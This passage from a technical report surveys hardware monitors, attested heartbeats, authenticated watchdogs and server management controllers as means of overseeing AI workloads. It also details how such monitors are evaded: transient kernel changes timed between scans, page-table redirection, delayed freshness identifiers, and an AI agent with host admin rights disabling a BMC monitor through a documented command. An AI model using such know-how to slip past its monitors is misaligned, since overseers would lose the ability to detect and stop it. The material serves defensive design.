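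She argued that a better card would not solve the problem, because the host could lock the altered settings until the next reboot. She also expected the attack to become easier, because AMD and Intel were preparing hardware called an IOMMU, which translates the memory addresses that cards use. On an ordinary computer, the host's operating system controls those translations and so determines what a card reads.

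Isolating a monitor does not ensure that it reads the right data. In Rutkowska's demonstration, an intruder could make the card inspect the wrong data without touching its program, memory or cable, all of which could still work perfectly. She concluded that engineers should perhaps redesign computers so that their state could be verified.

### Vigilare: watching the bus

A card with an accurate view of memory still misses any change that is undone before the next scan. In a transient attack, an intruder alters the kernel, uses the alteration briefly and then restores the original.

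Let *T* be the time between scans and *a* be how long the alteration lasts. If the intruder cannot predict when scans take place and *a* is shorter than *T*, the probability that a scan takes place during the alteration, and so has a chance to detect it, is *a*/*T*.

| Alteration lasts | Scan every 50 milliseconds | Scan every second | Scan every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 20% | 1% | 0.03% |
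| 50 milliseconds | 100% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 500 milliseconds | 100% | 50% | 1.7% |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |

The more separate alterations an intruder makes, the more likely a scan is to catch at least one. For *n* alterations, the chance is 1 − (1 − *a*/*T*)ⁿ. With one-second alterations and a 30-second interval, the chance passes 50% at the 21st alteration. However, an intruder who knows the schedule can avoid every scan, so Petroni and colleagues suggested making the intervals random. Random intervals don't improve the odds in the table.

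Vigilare, a 2012 design, monitors the host continuously instead. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017), a dissertation that includes this work, describes its two main parts. The Snooper connects to the host's system bus, which carries data between the processor and memory, and copies the traffic. It keeps only attempted writes to parts of the kernel that should never change after startup. The Verifier, a small separate computer with its own memory, examines those writes. Nothing legitimate writes to those regions, so a single write is enough to raise an alarm, even if the intruder later restores the original contents.

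Moon and colleagues compared the two approaches by building SnapMon, a snapshot monitor modelled on Copilot, on the same hardware. They then wrote a rootkit that altered the system call table for a set time before restoring it, and ran it 500 times. Vigilare detected every alteration, however short, with no discernible effect on the host's memory bandwidth. With a snapshot every 50 milliseconds, SnapMon detected every alteration longer than 50 milliseconds but reduced the host's memory bandwidth by 17.5% on average and about 40% at worst. With a snapshot every second, it detected about half of the alterations that lasted 500 milliseconds and at most 5% of those shorter than 50 milliseconds. These results closely match the simple formula. At intervals longer than a second, the average reduction in bandwidth fell to 0.5%.

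SnapMon ran on a small experimental system and monitored kernel regions totaling less than 1 MB. Its own processor took about five seconds to hash them, so the team added a special circuit that did it in 1.3 milliseconds. The exact overheads would differ on a server, but the tradeoff between overhead and detection would remain, because more frequent snapshots require more reading.

Another version of Vigilare could stop an attack as well as report it. The team placed it between the bus and the memory, where it checked the address of each write before letting it through and blocked any write to a protected region. This kept the original kernel intact in memory, so the machine did not need to reboot to recover it. The check added one clock cycle to a memory access that normally took 12, but long transfers avoided most of this delay because the next check overlapped with the current access.

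Vigilare must connect to the system bus, so a customer cannot plug it into a finished server. It also misses any change that does not reach the bus. Many processors hold recent changes in a cache, a fast memory close to the processor, and write them out later. If an intruder makes a change and undoes it while it is still in the cache, the Snooper never receives it. Moon acknowledges that this defeated one of the prototypes and cites later work that addressed the problem.

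### The 2014 address-translation attack

Copilot and Vigilare both watched fixed locations in memory. In 2014, Jang, Lee and colleagues showed in *ATRA* how an intruder could leave those locations untouched and make the host use others instead. One of them had also co-authored Vigilare.

The attack exploits the difference between virtual and physical addresses. Programs, including the kernel, refer to memory by virtual addresses. The processor looks up each virtual address in page tables to find the physical address, which identifies a place in the memory chips. The page tables are also in memory, and a register inside the processor holds the location of the first one.

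A monitor outside the processor needs physical addresses. On the 32-bit Linux systems that Copilot watched, it could calculate most of them by subtraction, because the kernel normally placed its fixed parts so that

physical address = virtual address − 0xC0000000.

The number is 3 gigabytes in hexadecimal. A kernel routine at virtual address 0xC0100000, for example, is at physical address 0x00100000, one megabyte from the start of memory. Vigilare used the same method.

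The formula describes how an uncompromised kernel arranges its memory, but the hardware does not enforce it. An intruder who controls the kernel can copy the system call table to another part of memory, alter the copy, and change the translation so that the usual virtual address maps to the copy. The original table remains unchanged where the monitor expects it, but the host no longer uses it. Copilot would compute the correct hash, and Vigilare would detect no write to the table. In the example fleet, the controller would keep sending signed heartbeats on time, with accurate reports that the watched memory was intact.

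Jang and colleagues distinguished two versions of the attack. The first alters the page tables or related data in memory. A monitor could watch those too, but the kernel creates new tables for each new process, so the monitor would have to find every new table before the intruder changed it. The second changes the register that points to the first page table. No off-processor monitor of the time could read the host's registers, so scanning memory more thoroughly would not have revealed the change itself.

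Jang and colleagues tested the attack on a 32-bit Linux machine with two rootkits, one that altered the system call table and one that hid a module from the kernel's list. Both rootkits worked. In a separate test, a program under attack used the relocated data more than a billion times and never reached the original. Memory bandwidth fell by 3 to 4%. Starting a program and making system calls slowed down more, but they judged that an administrator would not notice the overall effect.

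No hardware monitor was publicly available, so they could not run the attack against one. They argued from the published designs instead, and their argument is strong because the attack depends on the monitor not receiving certain information, rather than on a bug in any particular monitor.

Others had foreseen such attacks but doubted that they would work well. Petroni and colleagues thought that moving large parts of the kernel would require difficult changes to every running process. Vigilare's designers expected so much copying to produce unusual bus traffic. Jang and colleagues replied that an intruder could copy small pieces one at a time. They also considered defences that look for side effects, such as a second system call table in memory or a sudden drop in reads of the original table. Searching for duplicates helps only with data that should exist exactly once, and the intruder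 can generate false reads of the original to hide the drop.

A more direct remedy is to let the monitor read the missing register, which a later extension of Vigilare did by modifying the host's processor. The monitor can then check address translation from its true starting point, but only on processors whose manufacturer has connected the register to the monitor.

### The semantic gap

In security research, the semantic gap is the difference between the raw data an outside monitor receives and the meaning it has to extract from them. Software on the host can get a list of loaded modules from the kernel, but an off-processor monitor receives only bytes at physical addresses. To find the loaded modules, it needs the location of the kernel's module list, the layout of each entry, and the page tables in use. Its designers must build this information in as assumptions about the host, and an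 intruder who controls the host can make those assumptions false.

KI-Mon, a successor to Vigilare from 2013, illustrates how many assumptions even a simple question can require. It was designed to detect a module that removes itself from the kernel's list in order to hide, and Moon describes the procedure:

1. When a write on the bus adds a module to the list, KI-Mon copies the module's code from memory and computes its hash.
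2. It waits 30 milliseconds and then searches the list. If the module is still there, it is not hiding.
3. If the module has gone, KI-Mon checks whether the page tables still map the memory it occupied. Linux deletes this mapping when it removes a module normally.
4. If the mapping is still there, KI-Mon hashes that memory again. A match means that the code is still loaded although the list no longer includes it, so the module is hidden.

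Each step depends on a detail of Linux, so the procedure would stop working, even without an intruder, if a new version of the kernel stored the list differently. A module could also wait longer than 30 milliseconds before hiding, so Moon suggests repeating the check at several random times. Because the search follows the kernel's own page tables, the 2014 attack could lead it to the wrong copy of the list.

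Comparing hashes of unchanging code requires the fewest assumptions about the host. The monitor needs only the code's location and expected hash, which makes the method dependable, but it can detect only that something has changed. To determine what a machine is doing, the monitor must interpret constantly changing data, which requires many more assumptions. Most of what people want to know about an AI workload depends on such data, and the management controllers in today's servers receive even less of it than Copilot did.

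## Signed heartbeats and watchdogs that malware cannot defer, 2003 to 2026

Copilot reported over its own cable to a laptop, so nobody had to prove where a report came from. When a verifier receives heartbeats over a shared network, each message must include proof of who made it and when. Researchers were already describing attestation in 2003 and 2004, but most systems still use it only once, when a machine starts.

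*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies. It proposes repeating the attestation check for as long as a workload runs, because a workload that passes at boot can later load unauthorised code, pick up a rootkit or start sending data out.

Their evidence comes in three layers. The platform layer covers hardware and firmware, and the image layer covers loaded software. Both mostly describe the machine at boot or during installation. The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards, and the machine collects that evidence every 60 seconds by default. If an AI server's accelerators also attest, a server with eight of them must supply eight reports, and a single failure fails the whole server. Model files can exceed 100 GB, so the machine checks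 them while decrypting them, which avoids a long hash calculation at boot.

Spina and colleagues wrote the framework for TEEs. The program that judges the evidence runs inside the protected region or next to it. In the fleet of 1,000 servers, the trusted controller would judge the evidence.

### Three ways to show that a message is recent

A signature identifies the key that made a message but doesn't date it. Birkholz and colleagues compare three methods of dating one.

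**Synchronised clocks** are the simplest method. The sender includes the time in the signed message, and the receiver compares it with its own clock. Messages go only one way, so the method adds almost no traffic. But both clocks have to be right, and the receiver needs some evidence of how the sender sets its clock. Many TEEs have no clock and must take the time from outside, where an intruder may control it. An intruder who could make a controller's clock run fast could collect heartbeats dated up to an hour ahead, stop the monitor, and send each heartbeat at the time stamped on it.

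**Nonces** remove the need for a clock at the sender, because a signature over a nonce must be newer than the nonce. Each heartbeat requires an extra message, and the verifier must remember each nonce until the answer arrives. In the example fleet, the verifier would have to send 100 nonces a second. An attacker who blocks them can stop the heartbeats but can't make a device appear healthy. A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. A device could record its measurements at boot, store them, and sign them hours later when a nonce arrives. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to ensure that the values are still current.

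**Epoch identifiers** serve the same purpose as nonces, but for many machines at once. A distributor regularly sends the same identifier to every sender and receiver, and each sender includes the latest one in its messages. Only the distributor needs a clock. One broadcast every 10 seconds would replace 1,000 separate nonces, and the verifier would not have to keep a record for each server.

The copies don't all arrive at once, so the verifier has to accept a few recent identifiers as well as the newest. If a new identifier goes out every 10 seconds and some controllers receive it up to 15 seconds after the verifier does, the verifier must accept the current identifier and the two before it. A heartbeat can then be up to 30 seconds old and still pass.

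An attacker who can change the epoch identifiers could hold every machine in one epoch forever, so that old messages always pass as new. Authenticating the identifiers prevents this. An attacker who drops them causes a denial of service, because the controller keeps signing an old identifier and the verifier rejects its heartbeats as stale. A connection that numbers its messages will reveal the loss.

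Delay is harder to stop, because a delayed identifier is still genuine. Suppose an attacker controls the verifier's network connection and holds back each identifier and each heartbeat half a second longer than the one before. Identifiers then arrive every 10.5 seconds, which looks like ordinary congestion. After 1,200 of them, or three and a half hours, the verifier is ten minutes behind. The attacker can then take over a controller, and the verifier will keep receiving genuine heartbeats from before the takeover for another ten minutes.

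Birkholz and colleagues say that detecting drops and reordering doesn't prevent this attack. In the example fleet, the verifier can prevent it by issuing the identifiers itself. It then always has the current one, and delaying the controllers' copies only makes their heartbeats stale. Even a rough clock at the verifier would help, since 1,200 identifiers should have taken three hours and twenty minutes.

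An operator can also combine nonces with timestamps. If a controller's clock is reliable but shows a different time, the operator can measure the difference with one nonce exchange and rely on timestamps after that. With one nonce an hour for each server, the fleet would need 1,000 nonces an hour instead of 360,000.

### Building a heartbeat field by field

In the MITRE draft, a status message has four fields and a signature over all of them:

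*h* = (target, status, *c*, *t*), sent with *s* = Sign(*h*).

Here *c* is a counter and *t* is a timestamp. Each part closes off a particular attack or error.

| Part | What it holds | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The server that the message describes | An attacker presents a healthy server's message as a compromised server's |
| Status | Pass, alert or fail | The verifier learns that something is running, but not what it found |
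| Counter | A 64-bit number that goes up with each message | An attacker replays yesterday's message |
| Timestamp | The time of the message | An attacker holds a message back and delivers it late |
| Signature | Proof that the holder of the private key made the message | An attacker writes messages from scratch |
| Hash of the public key, inside the attestation | A link between the key and the measured software | An attacker signs with a key of their own |

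The draft calls the counter an "epoch ID", but it is largely unrelated to the epoch identifiers above, because it comes from the sender and never repeats within a session.

The last row shows how a signed heartbeat becomes an attested one. When the controller starts, it generates a new key pair in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key into its attestation, which it signs with a key built into the hardware. The verifier checks this attestation once and records the public key. After that, it needs to check only one signature per heartbeat. If the attestation did not include the hash, an intruder could forward a genuine attestation from a healthy controller and sign the heartbeats with an unrelated key.

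The same link can protect an encrypted connection, but many data centres use load balancers that decrypt traffic and encrypt it again. The verifier's connection then ends at the load balancer, so it is no longer linked to the attested machine. A signature on the message itself remains valid after this step, but it makes each message larger. Spina and colleagues require a signature scheme that should resist quantum computers, such as ML-DSA, whose smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes. At 8.64 million heartbeats a day, these signatures alone take up about 21 GB daily.

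At the start of a session, the example fleet's verifier would check the controller's attestation with a nonce, as before. It would also hash the controller's public key and compare the result with the hash in the attestation.

For every heartbeat after that, it would:

1. Check the signature with the recorded key.
2. Check that the target is the server to which the key belongs.
3. Reject the message unless its counter is higher than the last one accepted.
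4. Reject the message if its timestamp is too old.
5. Read the status and act on it.

If the last accepted counter was 5,012, the verifier discards a second message numbered 5,012 as a replay. It accepts a message numbered 5,015, but the gap shows that two heartbeats are missing. Over time, these gaps show how losses cluster, which the operator needs to know to choose a sensible timeout window. The counter doesn't show whether a message is recent, because an attacker could hold number 5,013 for an hour and then release it. Only the timestamp would show the delay, and only if the controller's clock is right. Spina and colleagues therefore also let the verifier ask for the current status directly, with a nonce that the signed reply must repeat.

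**A restart begins a new session.** After a reboot or a crash, the counter goes back to its starting value and the controller generates a new key. The verifier must stop trusting the old session and run the whole attestation again before accepting heartbeats. If a controller could report a restart and carry on as before, an intruder could easily reset the counter or bring in a new key. Under this rule, the server counts as untrusted for a short period after each routine restart.

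In large installations, messages often pass through a relay that collects results from many machines. An intruder who takes over the relay might hide a failure, replay an old pass or change a message. In the example fleet, each controller signs its own heartbeats, so the relay can't alter them unnoticed. In the MITRE draft, however, the relay signs the status messages, so a compromised relay could sign a false pass. The verifier should therefore also check the underlying evidence, which the machine's TEE signs with a key that the relay doesn't have. If the relay sends nothing for too long, the verifier treats it as untrusted.

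To catch a relay that hides failures, Spina and colleagues add a public log that lets anyone add entries but nobody remove them. If the log holds a failure for server 417 with counter 5,013, and the relay delivered a pass or nothing at all, the discrepancy exposes the relay. This is good evidence only if the results reach the log by a route the relay doesn't control and somebody compares the two records, although Spina and colleagues call it irrefutable proof. Even then, the discrepancy may be found too late to stop whatever the relay was hiding.

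### Heartbeats between the parts of a server

Components inside a server can exchange heartbeats too. DMTF, an industry association for systems management, maintains the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a set of messages that one component can use to authenticate another, request measurements of its firmware and open a secure session. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines a heartbeat request and acknowledgement. The SPDM specifications became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

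An SPDM heartbeat differs from the MITRE message in two ways. Both ends of a session share its keys, so either could have produced an acknowledgement, which means it can serve as proof to the component that requested it but not to an outsider. SPDM also uses a separate pair of messages for firmware measurements, so an acknowledged heartbeat provides no new information about the firmware.

The two kinds of heartbeat therefore suit different links. A trusted controller could use SPDM to stay in contact with each of the eight accelerators beside it, and send its findings to the distant verifier in its own heartbeats.

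### What a valid heartbeat leaves unproved

**The monitor may have changed between measurements.** As with Copilot's scans, several heartbeats can be based on one measurement. If the controller measures the monitor every 60 seconds, an intruder who alters it at a random moment and restores it 30 seconds later has a 50% chance of avoiding measurement.

Frequent measurements also miss changes to anything they don't cover. The kernel checks in the MITRE draft include hashing the system call table and the interrupt table, and comparing the loaded modules with an approved list. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder can use the kernel's tracing features to redirect kernel functions without changing either table or the loaded modules. Finding such changes requires listing all active tracing hooks. If a system doesn't do this, the gap has to be disclosed to anyone who relies on its results.

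**The monitor's inputs may be false**, as in the 2014 address-translation attack, or true but too coarse to reveal an intruder. The draft's checks on running programs compare which processes start and which connections they open with a profile of normal behaviour. They miss an intruder who stays within that profile, for instance by hiding stolen data in ordinary-looking requests for internet addresses.

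The part of the monitor that signs heartbeats can keep running after the main loop, which inspects the workload, has stopped. The four MITRE fields wouldn't reveal this, because a counter and a clock keep advancing whether or not the loop is running.

One more signed field would narrow this gap. Let *oᵢ* be everything the monitor has written since the previous heartbeat. The controller computes

*rᵢ* = Hash(*rᵢ₋₁*, *oᵢ*)

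and includes *rᵢ* among the signed fields. If the inspecting part hangs at noon, *oᵢ* is empty from the next full interval on. The verifier can compute the hash for an empty output by itself, so it recognises the hang at once, without having received any of the monitor's text. Because each value depends on the one before, nobody can later rewrite the output of an earlier interval without contradicting heartbeats that the verifier already holds.

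A 32-byte hash adds about 276 MB a day across the fleet. The full output can stay on the controllers, and the verifier can request samples and check them against the hashes. Sampling reduces traffic but slows detection. If the inspecting part kept writing the same stale line, the output would not be empty, and a verifier that examined a random 1% of intervals would take about 17 minutes on average to reach one with the stale line.

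Every output should contain something that only fresh work could have produced, so that repeating an earlier output is useless. The verifier could send a nonce that selects a block of unchanging memory, and the monitor would have to hash that block and include the hash in its output. A correct hash would show that the monitor's loop is running and can still read memory.

### A watchdog that only a remote server can defer

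Even a perfect heartbeat only informs the verifier. To act on a problem it detects, the verifier needs some power over a machine that may not carry out its commands. An ordinary watchdog timer can reset such a machine, but malware can keep sending the pulses that prevent the reset.

In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (2019), Xu, Huber and colleagues solved this problem for small networked devices such as air-quality sensors, traffic lights and lift controllers. An owner may have thousands of these spread over a wide area, and sending a technician to each one after an attack would take far too long. With their system, CIDER, the owner's central server, the hub, can force a device to run any code it chooses within a limited time. They call this power dominance. It goes beyond attestation, which only lets the hub check what a device is running.

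The main component is an authenticated watchdog timer (AWDT). It has three functions:

- `AWDT_Init(T, K)` starts the countdown. The watchdog will reset the device after *T* seconds, and it will accept messages only from the holder of the private key that matches the public key *K*. Nobody can cancel this call or repeat it until the next reset.
- `AWDT_GetNonce` returns a new nonce.
- `AWDT_PutTicket` hands the watchdog a deferral ticket, which contains the nonce, a number of seconds *d*, and the hub's signature over both. If the nonce and the signature are correct, the watchdog adds *d* seconds to the time remaining.

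The device's ordinary software, which an attacker may control, gets a nonce from the watchdog, sends it to the hub with an attestation, and passes the hub's ticket back to the watchdog. Malware could block this exchange, but the countdown would then run out. It can't forge a ticket without the hub's private key, and it can't reuse an old one because the nonce wouldn't match.

Each ticket adds to the time remaining, so the hub has to track how much time it has granted. If it granted a 600-second ticket every minute, a device would gain nine spare minutes each time, and after an hour it could run for nine hours without another ticket. An attacker who took over the device then would have those nine hours before it reset. To prevent this, the hub can record when each device is due to reset and grant only the time needed to reach the next deadline.

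In one version of CIDER, the watchdog is a separate small board that shares only two data wires and a reset wire with the main device. Its microcontroller costs less than $3 in bulk, and Xu and colleagues estimated that other parts could bring this below $1. The program has 200 lines of code plus a 3,600-line cryptographic library that its developers had mathematically proved correct. This is about as small as a trusted controller can be, and it doesn't inspect the main device, only resets it.

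### Latches, gated boot and tickets

A reset is of little use if the same malware starts again afterwards, so after every reset CIDER runs trusted code before any other software on the main processor. Latches protect this code from everything that runs later. A latch is a hardware lock that software can close but only a reset can open, so even malware with full privileges can't open it. Some latches block all access to a region of storage, which suits secret keys, and others block only writing, which suits program code. CIDER closes the latches just before it hands over control to other software.

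The trusted code also enables attestation. It reads a secret unique to the device, then latches it. It derives one key pair from the secret alone, so that pair stays the same for the life of the device. It derives a second pair from the secret and a hash of the main software, so that pair changes whenever the software changes. The code signs a certificate for the second pair with the first private key, erases that key from memory, and passes only the second pair to the main software.

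Xu and colleagues call the next step gated boot. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The trusted code hashes the main software and asks the hub for a nonce.
2. It signs the hash and the nonce and sends them to the hub.
3. If the hub approves, it returns a signed confirmation. The trusted code closes the latches, starts the watchdog and runs the software.
4. If the hub doesn't approve, it names a replacement. The trusted code downloads the replacement, installs it over the old software and runs that.

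Two older approaches do less than this. Secure boot refuses to start unexpected software, which can leave the device useless. Authenticated boot starts any software and reports what it started.

Contacting the hub at every start takes time, so the full design adds boot tickets. While the main software is running, it can request a ticket from the hub that permits one more start. The ticket contains a nonce that the trusted code generated at the last boot and then write-protected. After the next reset, the trusted code checks the hub's signature, the nonce and the hash of the software. If all three are valid, it starts the software without using the network. It also generates a new nonce, so each ticket works only once.

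The networking code is the part of CIDER most exposed to attack, so CIDER keeps it outside the trusted code, in a separate recovery program that runs only when the device has no valid boot ticket. The trusted code closes the latches and starts the watchdog before running this program, as it does for the main software. An attacker who broke into the recovery program could control the device only until the next reset.

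All this assumes that the device can reach the hub. If it can't, a sensor that only sends data can wait. A lift has to keep running, so it can start in **safe mode**, using write-protected software stored on the device. Its network connection stays off in this mode, so an attacker can't get in over the network. After a while, the device resets and tries the hub again.

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three boards.

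| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $240 | $35, plus a $120 base board | $15 |
| Extra start-up time with a boot ticket | 0.27 s | 0.48 s | 4.34 s |
| Extra start-up time without a boot ticket | 5.4 s | 7.4 s | 17.5 s |
| Extra start-up time with a small software update | 14.6 s | 19.5 s | 30.2 s |
| Slowdown with a deferral ticket every minute | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |
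| Slowdown with a deferral ticket every 5 minutes | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.16% |

The slowdowns are small, and some fall within the variation between measurements. The larger drawback is the amount of code that has to be trusted, about 23,000 lines on the HummingBoard. Systems that protect only secrecy and integrity don't need trusted storage and network drivers, but a system meant to guarantee recovery of the device needs both to work.

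CIDER protects only against remote attackers. It assumes that the hub is secure, since anyone with the hub's private key could defer resets forever or install their own software. It also assumes that nobody can cut a device off from the hub for long. Xu and colleagues cite Symantec's finding that less than 1% of one common type of network flooding attack lasted more than 24 hours in the third quarter of 2015. This is reassuring for a watchdog with a one-day timeout, which is their example, but offers little reassurance to an AI operator who wants resets within ten minutes.

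### Two variations

*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a similar system for even cheaper devices. The system needs no extra board because its authenticated watchdog is software running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the device's own chip. The TEE takes control of the chip's ordinary watchdog so that untrusted software can't reach it. Ordinary watchdogs can usually count for only a few minutes at most, so for longer deferrals the software in the TEE restarts the count a set number of times. For a ten-minute deferral with a one-minute watchdog, it restarts the count ten times and then stops.

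Running the watchdog on the same chip as untrusted software creates problems that a separate board avoids. The chip's deepest power-saving states stop its clock and therefore the watchdog, so malware could avoid a reset by putting the device to sleep. *The Lazarus Effect* prevents this by letting only the TEE change the power state and blocking every state that would stop the countdown. The TEE also limits how often untrusted software can write to flash memory, because malware could otherwise wear it out and ruin the device. The system took up about 14% of the chip's flash memory and, with one deferral ticket a minute, used 0.8% of the processor's time.

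Microsoft's *Cryptographic hardware watchdog*, a patent filed in 2019 and granted in 2022, moves the timer into the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs and servers. The TPM issues a challenge that only a token from a remote service can satisfy. If the service withholds the token, the device resets. Microsoft suggests intervals from ten minutes to a week and notes that a firmware update could add the feature to existing TPMs that have a suitable timer. Several of the inventors also worked on CIDER. The patent describes a design but provides no evidence that anyone has built it or tested it under attack.

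The patent adds two ideas that would be useful for AI monitoring. The first is a ticket that orders an immediate restart, so the remote service doesn't have to wait for the countdown. Malware might stop the ticket from reaching the watchdog, so the countdown is still needed as a fallback. The second is to run a monitoring program in a TEE on the device and give it a key that the watchdog needs. The host can still stop the TEE at will, so malware can stop the program from running, but the watchdog then never receives the key and resets the device.

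### From compromise to reset

Suppose a server in the example fleet has an authenticated watchdog, and the verifier also acts as the hub. The watchdog accepts a 600-second ticket just as its previous time runs out.

| Time | Event | Time left until reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The watchdog accepts a 600-second ticket | 600 s |
| 60 s | An attacker takes control of the host | 540 s |
| 120 s | The hub learns of the attack and withholds the next ticket | 480 s |
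| 600 s | The watchdog resets the host | 0 s |

The attacker controls the host for 540 seconds, including 480 seconds after the hub detected the compromise. Nothing the attacker does on the host can extend the countdown, but the reset can't undo any copying of data before it. If the watchdog had had 200 seconds left when it accepted the ticket, the reset would have come at 800 seconds.

A boot ticket can prolong the attack. If the host obtained one before the hub detected the attack, gated boot will start the same software once more. Malware that existed only in memory will be gone, but the attacker can exploit the same flaw again. With a starting timeout of 600 seconds, the second reset comes at about 1,200 seconds. By then the boot ticket is used up, and gated boot installs the corrected software. If the attacker changed the program files, their hash no longer matches, so gated boot repairs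 them at the first reset. Xu and colleagues recommend a shorter timeout to make up for the extra start.

Shorter deferral tickets would also limit the damage. With 60-second tickets and no spare time, the reset would come within a minute of the hub's decision, but a one-minute network failure would reset healthy servers too.

The timeline depends on the hub receiving notice of the attack at 120 seconds. CIDER doesn't provide that notice, because its deferral tickets depend on a boot measurement, which doesn't reveal an attack on the running program. Without another source of information, the hub would keep issuing tickets to a compromised machine.

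Attested heartbeats can supply that information. The hub could issue each server's next ticket only while the monitor's heartbeats arrive on time, pass every check and report no failure. If an intruder silenced the monitor, the server would reset without anyone sending a command. With a new ticket every five minutes, the hub would sign about 3.3 tickets a second for all 1,000 servers, far fewer than the 100 heartbeats a second it already checks. Some designs for AI accelerators apply the same principle to the chips, with licences that expire unless a remote party renews them.

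## Management controllers in AI servers: what they can see and how they have been broken, 2013 to 2026

CIDER's $3 watchdog board can reset a machine, but it can't observe what the machine is doing. A monitor needs more access, and AI servers already contain separate processors that have it. The DGX B300 comes with two of them, a baseboard management controller (BMC) and a data processing unit (DPU). Many data-centre machines also contain root-of-trust chips, small processors that measure a larger processor's software and sign the result.

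### Three places for a monitor

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a complete second computer (Moore, *Lights Out*, Black Hat 2026). It has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and usually runs Linux. It starts when the machine first receives mains power, before any software runs on the host. One login gives an administrator control of the host's screen, keyboard, boot disk, firmware updates and power.

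Some BMCs can also read the host's memory. In 2019 researchers used a controller made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to recover the keys of NotPetya, destructive malware, from a locked host. They needed no program on the host, and its operating system could not detect that the controller was reading memory. The method is the same as Copilot's, but it runs on a chip already in the server. It shares one of Copilot's weaknesses, because on Supermicro's boards the host can block the BMC's access through its settings for the IOMMU, the address-translation hardware.

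A root-of-trust chip reads far less than a management controller. It records hashes of the code that one processor runs at startup, which identify the software but not the workload. It also has few functions and accepts few commands, so an attacker has less to exploit.

A DPU handles network traffic, so a monitor on it could detect the host fetching data or contacting an outside machine, and could block the connection. Encryption would hide the contents of the traffic but not the addresses, timing or volume. In the DGX B300, however, eight ordinary network cards connect the accelerators to other servers, so most traffic between accelerators in a large training run would bypass the two DPUs.

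| | BMC | Root-of-trust chip | DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Temperatures, power, the host's screen and console; on some models, host memory | Hashes of the code that one processor booted | Network traffic that passes through it |
| What it can stop | The whole server | Nothing directly in Google's design, where a remote scheduler withholds work | Traffic that passes through it |
| Who writes the firmware | The server maker, a specialist supplier or an open-source project | Usually the chip's manufacturer | The card's manufacturer; the operator can add programs |
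| How it attests | Through a root of trust paired with it, if it has one | It signs its measurements and a nonce | Through a root of trust paired with it, if it has one |
| Paths from the host | A local command channel, sometimes a shared network port or a link into the BMC's memory | Requests for measurements | The driver and the card's settings, unless the operator has chosen the restricted mode |

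No single part is well suited to run the whole monitor. The BMC can cut the power, but attackers have more ways to reach it than any other part. The root-of-trust chip is the hardest for them to reach, but it can't observe a running job.

### How Google divides the work

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a system that splits these duties between parts. A machine in Google's data centres may have one root of trust for the main processor and another for a network card with its own processor. The check works as follows:

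1. When Google builds, repairs or updates a machine, its management software writes a policy for that machine. The policy lists each root of trust, its unique identity, the firmware it should run and the measurements it should report. The software signs the policy and stores it on the machine.
2. Before giving the machine any work, the job scheduler fetches the policy, checks the signature and confirms that Google hasn't revoked it.
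3. The scheduler sends a nonce to every root of trust. A component such as the BMC passes on the requests and returns the signed replies.
4. The scheduler compares the replies with the policy. If everything matches, the machine receives user data and short-lived credentials, which its jobs need to use other services.
5. If anything differs, the machine gets no customer jobs, and a repair system tries to reinstall its software.

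An intruder can't alter the policy stored on the machine under test without breaking its signature, and the revocation check detects an old copy. Storing the policy there also lets the scheduler keep working when a central database is down.

In this design, a compromised BMC could block or delay the replies, but it couldn't forge them because it doesn't have the keys. An operator could send a monitor's heartbeats through the BMC in the same way, without giving it the keys.

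Each root of trust signs with a key that depends on its own firmware, much like the second key pair in CIDER. If somebody finds a serious flaw in that firmware, Google can install a corrected version and accept only the new key.

Most attestation failures at Google come from faulty software updates, although some might be malicious. When failures rise during an update, the system stops the update automatically so that it doesn't disable more machines. If 40 servers in the example fleet of 1,000 fail attestation an hour after an update, the operator should therefore suspect the update first.

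Google runs the check at set points, such as just before scheduling a job, so it misses an intruder who breaks in while the job is running. Heartbeats could cover that period, but only if they come from a controller that the host can't reach.

### From the host to the BMC

BMCs often fail that condition by design. Moore describes five kinds of link between the host and the BMC, and neither end authenticates the other. These links let administrators conveniently configure a BMC from the server itself.

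In OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system that several manufacturers use, commands from the host's local channel run with administrator rights by default. Anyone with full control of the host can therefore create a BMC account or change a password. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts these commands, but the operator must turn it on. HPE deliberately offers a comparable login that requires no password.

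Two older generations of a widely used BMC chip were even more exposed, because they contained links through which host software could read and write all of the BMC's memory. The links were on by default, though firmware could switch them off. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019, and affected parts remained on sale for years.

An AI agent with administrator rights on the host might therefore need no hacking skill to stop a monitor on the BMC. It could create a BMC account with a documented command, log in and shut the monitor down. It might do so without meaning to evade anyone, for example while repairing a fault in remote management.

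An intruder on the BMC can also take over the host, because the BMC can supply a disk image that the host runs before its operating system loads. Adding a complicated monitoring program to the BMC gives attackers more code to exploit on a processor that already controls the server.

### The security record since 2013

In 2013 the researcher Dan Farmer showed that the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), the usual protocol for reaching baseboard management controllers (BMCs), has a flaw in its login procedure. The BMC sends a value derived from the password before the client has authenticated, so an attacker can test guesses offline without triggering a lockout. The specification requires this step, so a manufacturer can't remove it and still comply. The US government issued an alert that July, and a census the same year found about 100,000 BMCs on the public internet, roughly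 40% of them vulnerable.

Criminals were using BMC flaws to break into servers by 2018. In 2021 researchers found iLOBleed, malware that ran inside HPE controllers and could erase the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the controller, iLOBleed faked the update and stayed in place. Reinstalling the host's operating system didn't remove it either, because the BMC keeps its firmware in separate storage.

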